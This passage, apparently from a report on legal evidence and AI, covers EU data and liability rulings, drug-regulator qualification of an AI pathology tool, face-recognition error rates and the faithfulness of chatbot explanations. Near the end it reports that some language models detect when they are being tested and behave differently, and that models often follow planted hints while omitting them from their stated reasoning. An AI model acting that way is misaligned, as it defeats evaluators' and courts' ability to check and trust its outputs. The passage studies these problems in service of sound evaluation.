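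The *SCHUFA* case (2023) began when a German bank refused a woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave her a poor score. When she asked how the score had been calculated, SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also argued that it had made no decision, since the bank had refused the loan. The GDPR restricts decisions based solely on automated processing and entitles people to information about the logic behind them.

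The Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the bank could not have explained it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court looked at how the score was used, much as Roth would have evidence law look at how a machine reaches its conclusion. By the same reasoning, the software's match in the robbery case would be the real decision if the officer merely approved it. The ruling does not apply directly, because a separate directive governs data processing by police, but a defense lawyer could make the same argument.

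*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated credit check had found her not creditworthy enough. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that the explanation could include how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company claiming a trade secret had to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or national court, which would decide what the customer could see.

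This kind of explanation works well for credit. A customer who learns that an old address lowered her score can show that the address is wrong. It works less well for a face match. The police could truthfully tell the man that his photograph was the closest of 500,000 and that a different photograph might have ranked lower. He would then understand why the system matched him, but not know how often it matches the wrong person. To challenge the match, he needs the error rate for similar footage, which neither ruling requires anyone to measure.

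### When the product injures someone

The EU does have rules of proof for people injured by defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the new Product Liability Directive, replaces a 1985 law and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. A claimant does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove a defect, damage, and a causal link between them. Article 9 makes this easier through disclosure rules, and Article 10 sets out when courts must presume a defect or a causal link.

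Suppose a woman with diabetes buys an app in 2027 that uses AI to recommend insulin doses. One evening in March 2028, it recommends 18 units for a meal that usually needs six. She takes the dose, collapses and spends three days in the hospital. Her claim might then proceed as follows:

1. **She makes the claim plausible.** She produces the hospital record, a screenshot of the recommendation and her earlier doses. She does not yet have to prove that the app was defective.
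2. **The court orders disclosure.** The company must hand over relevant evidence that it has, such as that evening's logs, its test results and similar complaints. The judge limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can restrict who sees trade secrets. The judge can also require the company to present the material in a form that she can understand.
3. **The company does not comply.** The court then presumes that the app was defective.
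4. **The court considers the cause.** A collapse is a typical result of too much insulin, so the court also presumes that the defect caused her injury.
5. **The company may respond.** It can rebut either presumption, for instance by showing that she typed 180 grams of carbohydrate instead of 60.

The case would be harder if the company had disclosed everything and even its own engineers could not explain the 18 units. Article 10(4) covers this situation. The court must presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult for the claimant and she shows that the defect, the link or both are likely. She needs some evidence for this, such as complaints from other users or a test in which the app gives a sensible dose for the same meal, but she does not have to explain how the model works.

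The directive thus reverses the English presumption that a computer worked properly. A manufacturer that withholds its records may now lose the case as a result. Mondaq's *Defective by design* traces the idea to *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), in which the Court of Justice allowed national courts to infer from serious, specific and consistent evidence that a vaccine was defective, even without scientific consensus.

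How much pressure the disclosure rule creates will depend on the judges. *Product risks today*, by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the directive does not define a failure to disclose. A court might reach different conclusions about a company that refuses outright, one that produces half the logs, and one that sends them six months late. The rule also covers only evidence the company has, so a company with no logs has none to disclose. The directive partly addresses this by letting a court presume a defect if a product lacks logging that safety law requires. But the insulin app would probably count as a medical device, and the AI Act's logging duty for those does not begin until August 2028, five months after the woman's collapse.

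The directive also covers only certain harms, including death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy on their own. A sub-postmaster who repaid money that was never missing could not recover that payment under it. The man matched by the face search could recover only if the arrest had caused harm such as a medically recognized psychological injury. The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive to ease the burden of proof in fault-based claims, but withdrew it in 2025.

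### The right to challenge digital evidence

Criminal defendants rely more on the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds every EU member state and 19 other countries. The European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, applied the Convention to digital evidence in *Yalçınkaya v. Türkiye* (2023).

A Turkish court sentenced Yüksel Yalçınkaya, a teacher, to six years and three months in prison for belonging to the organization that Türkiye blames for the attempted coup of 2016. The decisive evidence was data from the Turkish intelligence service showing that he had used ByLock, an encrypted messaging app. He disputed the data and asked for the raw files and an independent examination. The courts did not give him the files and did not explain why.

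His doubts were reasonable. In December 2017, Turkish prosecutors acknowledged that other software had directed 11,480 phone numbers to ByLock's servers without their owners' knowledge. The connection records were genuine, but the conclusion that these owners had used ByLock was false, and a face match carries the same risk.

The European Court found the trial unfair. Under the ruling, a court may withhold the raw data only if it explains why and gives the defendant some other real opportunity to test the evidence. The Turkish courts had done neither. The ruling created no special standard for electronic evidence, so defendants could use the same argument about AI output. A Turkish court nevertheless convicted Yalçınkaya again in September 2024.

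Like the German ruling on speed-camera files, the judgment concerns information that the authorities already have. It would help a defendant get the vendor's instructions and the search log from the police, but not a validation study that nobody had carried out.

### Can a breach keep an output out of a trial?

The AI Act does not tell criminal courts to exclude the output of a system that breaks its rules. National law decides whether to exclude it, and the rules differ between countries. Italy's criminal procedure code bars evidence acquired in breach of a legal prohibition. German judges usually weigh the seriousness of the breach against the public interest in solving the crime. The European Court of Human Rights leaves admissibility to national law and considers whether the trial as a whole was fair. So a face search that the police never documented could be unusable in one country and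 carry full weight in another.

EU law might still require exclusion in some cases. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which concerned the mass retention of phone and internet records, the Court of Justice held that criminal courts must disregard evidence obtained through such retention in breach of EU law when three conditions hold:

- the accused cannot comment on it effectively;
- it belongs to a field that the judges know nothing about;
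- it is likely to have a preponderant influence on their findings.

The court took a similar approach in 2024 to messages from the encrypted phone service EncroChat.

The three conditions fit a face match well if the defense has no error rates and the judge has no technical training. But in *La Quadrature du Net*, the unlawful retention made the evidence available. A vendor that fails to declare its system's accuracy on dark footage also breaks EU law, but that omission is not how the police obtained the match. The argument for disregarding the match is stronger if the officer ignored the instructions or left the search out of the file. No court can settle the question for the high-risk duties until those duties apply.

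Exclusion is also a clumsy remedy for poor documentation. A missing log does not make the match wrong, and sometimes the accused wants to use the output, as when the search ranked another man first. A judge could instead give an undocumented match little weight and say so in the judgment. That would be fairer to both sides, although it would give the police less reason to keep good records than exclusion would.

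### Will judges trust a compliant system too much?

The opposite risk is that judges will trust a system too much because it meets every requirement. Once a speed camera has official approval, a German judge needs to say little about its reading unless the driver points to a specific problem. Lawyers for the state could argue for similar treatment of high-risk AI, which will carry the CE mark, a maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules.

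The comparison would overstate how thoroughly AI tools are tested. PTB tests each model of speed camera against reference equipment before approving it, and a speed camera measures only speed. The developer of a tool that rates witness credibility will itself assess whether the tool meets requirements that set no minimum accuracy. Even a sound assessment would cover a system's intended purpose in general, not its reliability on a single frame from a particular ceiling camera. The law also presumes that a product following the standards complies with the Act, and a judge could mistake this for a presumption that the product's output is correct.

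Nobody can yet measure how often judges will make this mistake. Free evaluation of evidence offers some protection, because judges must justify their conclusions. But a judge who relied almost entirely on the match can still mention the defendant's height and jacket in her judgment, and a higher court would struggle to tell what had persuaded her. The *SCHUFA* ruling dealt with the same problem in banking, where a human signature on the refusal did not show that a human had made the decision.

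The documents the AI Act requires could make such reasoning easier to check. If the vendor's instructions were in the file, the judge could state the accuracy the vendor declares, the conditions under which it was measured, and how far the shop video met them. She could also say what she would have concluded without the match. An appeal court could require this under its existing power to review reasons, but it would need the instructions in the file, and the Act does not require the police to put them there.

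## Drug regulators: accepting a tool's output for one stated use

Judges in the EU will have to decide case by case how much weight to give an AI output, even when the police have followed every rule in the AI Act. Drug regulators sometimes decide in advance. A developer submits a tool for examination, and if the results are good enough, the regulator agrees to accept the tool's outputs as evidence in later drug applications. The agreement covers one purpose and one version of the tool. Regulators call this procedure *qualification* and the agreed purpose the *context of use*.

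Qualification ties the status of an output to the tool's stated function more closely than any court rule does. A face-search vendor can describe its product loosely and leave lawyers to argue about what a match proves. A developer seeking qualification has to state the use in writing, test the tool for it, and accept that the regulator's agreement covers only that use. The developer needs data to support everything it claims, but if it claims too little, few drug companies will want the tool.

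### Scoring liver biopsies

The first AI tool to receive this status from both the European Medicines Agency and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was AIM-NASH, now called AIM-MASH, from the Boston company PathAI. It scores liver biopsies in trials of drugs for MASH, a severe fatty liver disease formerly called NASH. Pathologists grade fat from 0 to 3, inflammation from 0 to 3, "ballooning" (swollen, damaged cells) from 0 to 2, and scarring from 0 to 4. Researchers use these grades to decide who may enter a trial and often whether the drug has worked. Pathologists often disagree about the grades, so trials commonly use two pathologists, with a third to settle disagreements.

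PathAI's software uses one group of neural networks to label each pixel of a scanned slide as fat, inflammation, scar tissue and so on, and a second group to turn the resulting map into grades. PathAI trained the second group on scores from ten pathologists. The company estimated how far each pathologist tended to score high or low so that the finished tool's grades would not reflect those tendencies.

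The European agency's committee on human medicines adopted its opinion in February 2025 and announced it in March. According to the announcement, as reposted in VPH Institute's *EMA qualifies first artificial intelligence tool to diagnose inflammatory liver disease (MASH)*, the committee can now accept evidence from the tool as scientifically valid in future applications. This settles roughly what a lawyer would call admissibility, but the committee still has to decide whether a particular drug works.

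The main study, described in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025), used 1,501 biopsy samples from three completed drug trials. Panels of expert pathologists set a reference grade for each sample. Eight pathologists then graded samples unaided, with at least three grading each sample, and six graded them with the tool.

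PathAI measured agreement with the reference grades by a statistic called weighted kappa. Let D be the average gap, in grades, between two sets of scores, and let C be the average gap if someone paired the same scores at random. Then

weighted kappa = 1 − D / C

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. At 0.65, the average gap between ratings is 35 percent of what chance would produce.

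| Feature | Pathologist with the tool | Pathologists unaided | Tool alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fat | 0.677 | 0.674 | 0.675 |
| Inflammation | 0.419 | 0.297 | 0.416 |
| Ballooning | 0.563 | 0.414 | 0.562 |
| Scarring | 0.653 | 0.645 | 0.636 |

PathAI had to show that pathologists using the tool were no more than 0.1 worse than unaided ones. Those using the tool met this standard on all four features and did clearly better on inflammation and ballooning, which people find hardest to grade. The FDA qualified the tool on December 8, 2025. In its announcement, the FDA (2025) said only that agreement with the experts was similar with and without the tool.

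The figures are less impressive in absolute terms. In one published comparison, agreement between two expert panels was 0.71 on scarring and 0.83 on fat. The European agency accepted PathAI's reply that such studies used different slides and methods, but noted that some questions remained. In its press release, PathAI (2025) calls the tool as accurate as "a consensus of pathologists", a generous summary of an exploratory analysis in which the tool did slightly worse than a panel, though within the permitted margin.

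The tool's main weakness is mild disease. Under 1 percent of the samples had no scarring, because companies rarely recruit such patients. In separating the two lowest stages of scarring from the rest, pathologists with the tool scored 0.497 and unaided pathologists 0.539, and the results did not rule out a shortfall of more than 0.1.

PathAI also rescored several finished trials with the algorithm alone. In a trial of a drug called pegbelfermin, the benefit was statistically significant when the algorithm graded the biopsies but not when people graded the same biopsies. In a trial of semaglutide, the lower doses looked less effective than before. The agency found it reassuring that the changes went in both directions. Still, the pegbelfermin result shows that accepting a tool can change whether a trial's result is positive.

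### How much the human reader decides

The agreed context of use describes the tool as an aid to a single pathologist, who checks that the sample is usable, looks for signs of other disease, and accepts or rejects each grade. The FDA calls pathologists "fully responsible for final interpretation".

The workflow that the European Medicines Agency accepted gives pathologists less room to disagree with the tool than this suggests. A pathologist whose own grade is one point away from the tool's still records agreement. The slide goes to a second pathologist only if the gap is two points, and if the two pathologists cannot agree, the first one's grade is final. In the study, pathologists differed from the tool by one grade in 15 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the feature, and by two grades in fewer than 2 percent.

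A trial may count a patient as improved when scarring falls by a single stage, so a difference of one grade can matter a great deal. The agency accepted the rule because it limits the influence of individual habits, which had made the scores inconsistent. That is a reasonable trade for a drug trial. But the human review barely changed the accuracy of the grades, as the last column of the table shows, and its main value is probably in catching poor slides and unexpected diseases. The legal scholar Coleman wants a human witness for machine evidence to be able to overturn the machine's answer, but a pathologist in this workflow can do so only when the disagreement is large.

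### The FDA's seven steps

Qualification approves a tool for every drug company at once, but most AI evidence reaches the FDA as part of one company's application. The FDA had seen more than 500 submissions with AI components since 2016 by the time it proposed a general method for judging them. *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025), a nonbinding draft, sets out the method in seven steps.

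The company first states the question that the model will help to answer. It then defines the context of use, including what other evidence will bear on the question. The third step is to assess *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the answer with the consequences of a wrong decision. The FDA illustrates these steps with two invented cases:

| | Sending trial participants home | Checking how full vials are |
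| --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Which participants have a low risk of a life-threatening reaction and need no overnight monitoring? | Do the vials contain the right volume? |
| Context of use | The model alone sorts participants, using their characteristics and lab values | The model checks images of every vial, and staff also measure a sample from each batch |
| Influence | High | Low |
| Consequence of a wrong decision | High | High |
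| Model risk | High | Medium |

The same model could therefore carry a different risk if another company used it. If doctors also reviewed each participant before sending anyone home, the model would have less influence and would need less proof.

The fourth step is a plan for showing that the model is credible, with stricter pass marks for riskier models. The plan describes the model, the data behind it, and how the company will test it on data that played no part in its development. Every performance figure should come with a confidence interval. If a person will work with the model, the company should test the two together. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss the plan with its staff before carrying it out, which makes it harder to choose a flattering test afterwards. (PathAI had not documented its pass marks before an early internal test of AIM-NASH, though it had for the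 main study.)

The company then carries out the plan and reports the results, including any departures from the plan. Finally, the company and the FDA consider whether the model is good enough for its context of use. If it isn't, the company can:

- add other evidence, so that less depends on the model;
- test more rigorously or add development data;
- introduce controls that reduce the risk;
- change the modeling approach;
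- narrow the context of use or give it up.

In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency jointly published ten principles for AI in drug development. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* describes them as high-level and short of formal guidance. The seven steps remain the more useful model for a judge because they produce an answer about a particular use.

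### Slow, narrow and dependent on cooperation

PathAI first met the FDA about the tool on January 28, 2020, according to its *Follow-up Qualification List of Issues Response*. It was still revising its qualification plan in March 2023, and the FDA decided almost six years after the first meeting. The European process took more than four years. AI was not the only cause of delay, since the FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) for GLDH, a marker of liver damage that involves no AI, came nearly two years after the final package arrived. A face-search vendor that replaced its model twice a year would go through about a dozen versions in a process as long as PathAI's.

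The procedure also suits a tool with a small, fixed task. AIM-NASH gives four grades on an established scale, for one disease, from slides scanned on one model of scanner. The European agency limited its opinion to that scanner because PathAI had not validated any other. A general chatbot has no fixed task, though a regulator could qualify one for a single use, such as translating messages between two named languages.

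Freezing the tool also causes problems. The European opinion covers only the locked version, and major changes may require a new qualification. The agency has no procedure for amending an opinion, so every drug company that uses the tool must document all changes made since the opinion, even minor ones, in its own application. PathAI's list of major changes includes enhancements to existing features, so the tool could lose its qualification if it is improved. The company told the agency in 2023 that it had no specific plans to improve the product. A locked model can also perform worse if laboratories start to prepare or scan slides differently, and the agency acknowledges that nobody has a satisfactory way to manage this yet.

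Cooperation is the least visible requirement. PathAI answered two rounds of written questions to get approval. Drug companies supplied slides from their finished trials, and they had their own reasons for wanting a consistent reader. Suppose 40 percent of patients improve on a drug and 20 percent improve on a placebo. If the reader misses one improvement in ten and wrongly reports improvement in one in ten of the other patients, the trial will show 42 percent against 26 percent. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, and the company may fail to prove that its drug works. Random errors like these tend to hurt the company that chose the reader, whereas errors in a face search mostly harm the person it names.

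### What a court could borrow

A court cannot adopt a regulator's decision as it stands. A drug trial can tolerate a fairly inaccurate reader because it compares large groups, and errors that affect both groups equally make a difference between them harder to detect but do not reverse it. A robbery trial concerns one man, with no second group to compare him with. The regulator has also agreed to the tool, employs scientists who can question the developer, and can refuse the drug, whereas the defendant never agreed to the face search and had no say in how it was tested.

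AIM-MASH could end up in court if, for example, a woman sued a hospital for missing early liver disease and her lawyer had the tool score her old biopsy. The tool has been tested more than most AI that a judge will see. But PathAI states that it is not for diagnosis, the hospital may have used a different scanner, and the validation data are thinnest for early disease. Two regulators have accepted the tool, though not for this use. Her lawyer could cite the agreement figures in the published European opinion, and the hospital's lawyer could cite the weaknesses it describes.

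A similar public file would be the most valuable thing to copy. An independent body could qualify a version of a face-search program for a named use and specify the lowest image quality and largest database allowed, and the training required of the examiner who reviews the candidate matches. It would test the software and the examiner together and publish the error rates. The judge would then decide whether the police had stayed within that use, which is an easier question than whether the software is reliable in general. The defendant could still challenge both the qualification and its application to the case.

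The FDA's idea of model risk would also transfer well to courts. A wrong conviction is a serious consequence regardless of the other evidence, so under the FDA's scheme a face match used at trial would always carry at least medium risk. Other evidence would lower the match's influence only if the police had obtained it independently. The FDA leaves drug discovery out of its framework, and a molecule that AI suggests must still pass trials that the suggestion does not affect. But a court version would have to cover investigative leads, because a face match can affect what evidence the police gather next.

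Defendants' interests would also need to be represented before the decision. The European Medicines Agency published its draft opinion on AIM-NASH in December 2024 and took comments for seven weeks. A body that qualified forensic tools could do the same and invite defense lawyers to propose test images, such as dark footage from ceiling cameras. These lawyers could not represent every future defendant, but they would be more likely than the vendor or the police to request tests the software might fail.

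## Can testing stand in for explanation and cross-examination?

Inviting defense lawyers to propose test images makes sense only if testing can replace some of the questioning that courts have traditionally relied on. People who agree on most other points about AI evidence disagree about whether it can. Some think a low measured error rate is enough to justify relying on an output, even if nobody can explain how the system reached it, while others think a defendant cannot fairly challenge an output that nobody can explain.

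Supporters of testing can point out that the law already allows reliance on sources that explain nothing. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a drug dog's good results in a certification or training program can justify police in relying on its alert to search a car. Human experts can explain their conclusions, but a fingerprint examiner can describe every ridge she compared and still be wrong, and the jury cannot learn from her description how often that happens. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (Cuellar, To and Mehrotra, 2025) lists false positive rates of 0.0001 percent for face recognition, 0.1 percent for fingerprint comparison and 1.01 percent for matching firearms. The face-recognition figure comes from comparisons of good photographs, so it makes the software look somewhat more accurate than it is.

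On the other side, *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) argues that the right to be heard weakens when neither the defense nor the court can follow the logic behind an output. It cites *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which Wisconsin's highest court let a judge consult a proprietary risk score at sentencing but warned courts not to rest a sentence on such a score alone. Error rates are also averages over thousands of cases, so they can hide conditions that make an error much more likely in a particular defendant's case. A face matcher that errs once in a thousand comparisons might err nearly every time the man in the picture wears a hood. Someone who could see how the software worked might notice this problem.

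Better tests would partly answer that objection, since a study of hooded men would reveal the same problem. But someone has to think of testing for hoods first. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether the test resembled the case, and an explanation is one way to discover a difference that matters.

### The same software in two uses

Suppose the police search a gallery (the set of stored photographs) of one million people with a frame from the shop video. The software wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. If the robber's photograph is in the gallery, the software finds it 95 percent of the time. The police think there is an even chance that it is there. On average, one search then returns:

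- wrong names: 1,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10
- right names: 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475

About 4.5 percent of the returned names are right (0.475 / 10.475).

The ranking helps because the robber will usually score near the top if he is in the gallery. But even if he always came first, the top name could be right in at most 47.5 percent of searches, since half the time he is not in the gallery.

Now suppose the police never ran a search. They stopped a man because the shop's stolen cash bag was in his car, and on that evidence they put the chance that he is the robber at one in two. They compare his photograph with the frame, using the same software and the same minimum score. The software would match 95,000 of every 100,000 guilty men in this position and one of every 100,000 innocent men, so a match is now wrong about once in 95,000 times.

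| | Search of a million photographs | Comparison with one suspect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that this man is the robber, before the match | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 |
| How many times likelier a match is if he is the robber | 95,000 | 95,000 |
| Chance that he is the robber, after the match | About 4.5 percent | About 99.999 percent |

The middle row is the same because the software is the same. A match multiplies the odds by 0.95 / 0.00001, or 95,000, so the final odds depend on the odds the police started with. An error rate therefore applies to a particular use of a system, not to the system in general, which is why drug regulators give approval for a specific context of use.

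The even odds for the man with the cash bag must come from evidence other than his face. If the police had picked him because a witness thought he looked like the robber, an error rate measured on random pairs of people would no longer apply to him. For the same reason, running a name from the search through the same software again adds nothing.

A stricter minimum score also changes the result. If it cut false matches to one in ten million comparisons and the hit rate to 70 percent, the search would return 0.1 wrong names and 0.35 right ones on average, so a returned name would be right 78 percent of the time. The police would also miss more robbers. These figures all assume that a search works like a million separate comparisons. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* reports that some search programs do not, so only a test of searches can measure their errors.

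### Do test results carry over to real cases?

NIST runs the best-known tests of face recognition, and vendors advertise their rankings. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software had achieved top results in NIST's search benchmark, which the company calls operationally relevant. But NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) explained that its low error rates came mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy would decline in other circumstances. For airports, NIST (2021) recommended that officials run further tests with their own cameras.

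According to NIST, misses in face recognition depend strongly on image quality. They can happen when dark skin is poorly lit or when the camera isn't adjusted for a very tall or short person. False matches, by contrast, occur even between pristine photographs, mainly because some people look alike, and they can be more common for groups under-represented in the training images.

The experiment by Cuellar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They generated 50,000 artificial faces, degraded samples of them in five ways (contrast, brightness, blur, pose and resolution), and searched each one against a gallery of 167. Blur and low resolution added the most misses. False matches were most common when the picture was close to its original quality, which is when an investigator is least likely to doubt the result. Error rates were generally higher for women and Black people.

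The robber's grainy frame might therefore be safer than a sharp one, but only if the police discard matches below a minimum score. Tests on a gallery of 167 also provide little evidence about searches of a gallery of millions. No laboratory test covers everything officers do. Cuellar and colleagues mention an officer who pasted features from sharper pictures onto a suspect's photograph before searching.

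Britain has a test of the kind NIST recommends. The National Physical Laboratory examined the software that police forces use to search more than 19 million custody photographs. NPL (2025) evaluated the version in service, Cognitec's FaceVACS-DBScan ID 5.5, for the searches the police actually run. The AI Incident Database carries a news report quoting the results at one of the lower settings. They show how often a search for someone who was not in the database returned a wrong person anyway:

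| Person searched for | Searches returning a wrong person |
| --- | --- |
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A single average would understate the risk for a Black woman and overstate it for a white man. The rates also depend on the minimum score, which the police chose partly for convenience. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher minimum score. The share of searches producing possible matches fell from 56 to 14 percent. Forces complained, and the chiefs reversed the order a month later. Some of the lost matches were probably correct, but we can't tell from these figures how many.

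The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose the setting now in use, so a suspect cannot tell which error rates apply to him. A good test existed for more than a year without helping anyone challenge a match. Even the ICO, the data protection regulator, learned of the bias only in late 2025, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

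Testing the software alone also leaves out the people who act on its results. In *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026), 104 students learned a man's face from photographs and then looked for him in a lineup of six pictures. Most lineups replaced him with the closest lookalike that face-recognition software had found in a set of booking photographs. Students picked the innocent lookalike in 8 or 9 percent of lineups when the software had searched 500 or 5,000 photographs, and in 20 percent when it had searched 24,000.

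Every student who picked a face from the lineups drawn from the largest gallery was wrong, yet these students rated their confidence at 6.2 out of 10 on average, compared with 5.4 for the middle gallery. The study used only eight target faces, all of Black men, and took the largest gallery from a different release of the data, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. But police galleries are far bigger than the study's. In one wrongful arrest in Michigan, the police searched 49 million photographs, and an examiner chose the ninth of 243 candidates.

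The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in the United States as of March 2026. One was of Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a lineup that followed a face search. An Indiana law that took effect in 2026 bars police from holding a lineup after a face search unless they have other evidence against the suspect. The US Justice Department advises officers to treat face-search results only as leads, never as the sole basis for identification or probable cause. The advice is sensible, but the lineup experiment supports Roth's warning that a match can shape the evidence that seems to confirm it.

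Other forensic software has similar trouble outside the laboratory. Vela and Pellicer (2026), in *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program that sorts computer network traffic into normal activity and various attacks. It did well on every benchmark they used during development, but on a recording of real traffic it labeled all the legitimate activity malicious. They traced the fault to their training procedure, which had always taught the program two classes whatever the data contained. After they corrected it, the program recognized about 87 percent of normal traffic, so it still mistook about one legitimate connection in eight for an attack.

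### Why document-review software has a record

Judges already accept test results for one kind of legal software. Lawyers in large lawsuits may have to search millions of files for those the other side has requested, and many use software that learns from examples which files are relevant. American courts have accepted this method, called technology-assisted review, since 2012.

The parties can check the software on the documents in dispute. Suppose it selects 100,000 files out of a million, and reviewers find that 80,000 of these are relevant. They then read a random 2,000 of the 900,000 it rejected and find ten relevant ones. That suggests the software missed about 4,500 relevant files, so it found 80,000 of an estimated 84,500, or roughly 95 percent. Because the sample comes from the case, the parties don't have to argue about whether the test resembles the case.

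Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, explains why generative AI has no comparable record. Document review has a fixed set of files, a reviewer can establish the right answers for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is a rate. Checking a chatbot's work may take as long as doing it, every text is unique, and a single invented case in a court filing is a failure whatever the average error rate. Omissions are even harder to check, because nothing in a summary of a message thread points to a message it left out.

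Williams goes slightly too far in concluding that statistical methods do not apply to a generated document. A researcher could have a chatbot summarize 500 old message threads and count the bad summaries. The resulting rate would describe the next summary about as well as a false match rate describes the next face search. The obstacle is the work of deciding what a good summary of each thread would have contained.

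New York's courts and bar associations keep asking for error rates that nobody has measured, and Williams shows that they rely instead on training, checklists and human review. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a Mississippi case, a lawyer filed invented material despite their firm's written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output. Each existing study covers a few products at one point in time. Under the note to draft Rule 707, a judge would ask whether anyone has validated the process in similar circumstances, and for most chatbot output the answer would be no.

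### Repeat runs and changed versions

A chatbot can also give different answers to the same question. It usually picks each word partly at random, but its answers can still vary when the randomness is switched off. In September 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, put the same question to a Chinese model a thousand times with the randomness off and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because the rounding in the model's arithmetic depended on how many other users' requests the server was handling. After they rewrote that part of the software, all thousand answers were identical.

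So a vendor can remove this variation from a forensic product, which makes an output reproducible but no more accurate. The larger worry for a court is that a party may show only its best answer, a gap that Ontario's draft rule on prompts leaves open. If a chatbot has a one-in-five chance each time of giving the answer a lawyer wants, a lawyer who asks ten times has an 89 percent chance of getting it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

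A new version can make an old test irrelevant. Williams notes that performance is often unstable even within a single named version, because companies change their models continuously. Police may also run an old version while the vendor points to results for a new one. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that Cognitec was selling version 5.9 when the laboratory tested 5.5. The company said its upgrades had significantly reduced bias, but they did not help anyone the police had searched for with 5.5.

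Vela and Pellicer freeze the tested model and record its hash so that an investigator can show that the model applied to the evidence is the one they certified. This solves the problem of silent updates, but a frozen copy of their faulty classifier would also have passed the hash check.

Unlike thermometers and face matchers, some language models can detect from the wording or setting that they are probably being tested, and they may behave differently when they do. Most of the evidence for this comes from safety tests, not forensic work, so nobody knows how much it matters for tasks such as summarizing messages. A careful evaluator would still avoid questions that look like exam questions and would mix old cases with known answers into the model's ordinary work.

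### Can an AI system explain itself?

A lawyer can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and many models also write out their reasoning before they answer. If these explanations reflected how the model reached its answer, questioning the model would be something like cross-examination. Researchers test whether they do by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the explanation mentions it.

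Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one pointing to a wrong answer. One hint attributed the answer to a Stanford professor, and another told the model that it had chosen that answer before. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in their written reasoning in 69.7 percent of them. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. For the hint about an earlier answer, the overall rate was 35.5 percent.

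The same thing could happen in a police station. An officer might type "we think this is Daniel, can you confirm?" and attach two photographs. The model might agree and describe the jaw and the ears. If the officer's suggestion produced the answer, the jury may never learn that from the model's explanation.

A simple keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. For one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 percent and zero. Young describes this as the models suppressing what they know, though replies to multiple-choice questions may omit the hint simply because they are short. Either way, a court that receives only the final answers would miss most of these references.

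These percentages are rough. Young ran each question only once without a hint, so some answers may have changed by chance, leaving no influence from the hint to report. A different way of judging the same 10,276 cases gave 82.6 percent instead of 69.7. An earlier experiment on one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, found 39 percent where Young found 74.8. Young used more explicit hints and a broader test of what counts as acknowledgment. Young also suspects that the service supplying the model updated it between the experiments, and so could not be sure that both had tested the same model.

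The reliability of a model's written reasoning seems to depend on the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews research showing that a model may keep writing out its reasoning long after it has settled on an answer, but that the reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also links the role of the reasoning to the difficulty of the task. Written reasoning is therefore probably more reliable for a multi-step calculation of lost profits than for a comparison of two faces, where a model may reach its answer from the images before it writes anything.

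The most encouraging results come from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, who asked whether an explanation helps an observer predict what a model will do next. They gave 18 models short profiles, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected an answer and an explanation for each. Five other models then guessed how the first would answer a slightly different profile, once with the explanation and once without. The measure is

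gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70 percent of the time without the explanation and 79 percent with it, the explanation cuts errors by 30 percent (0.09 / 0.30). The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 percent on this measure. Their own explanations also helped more than explanations written by other, stronger models, which suggests that a model has some information about itself that outsiders lack.

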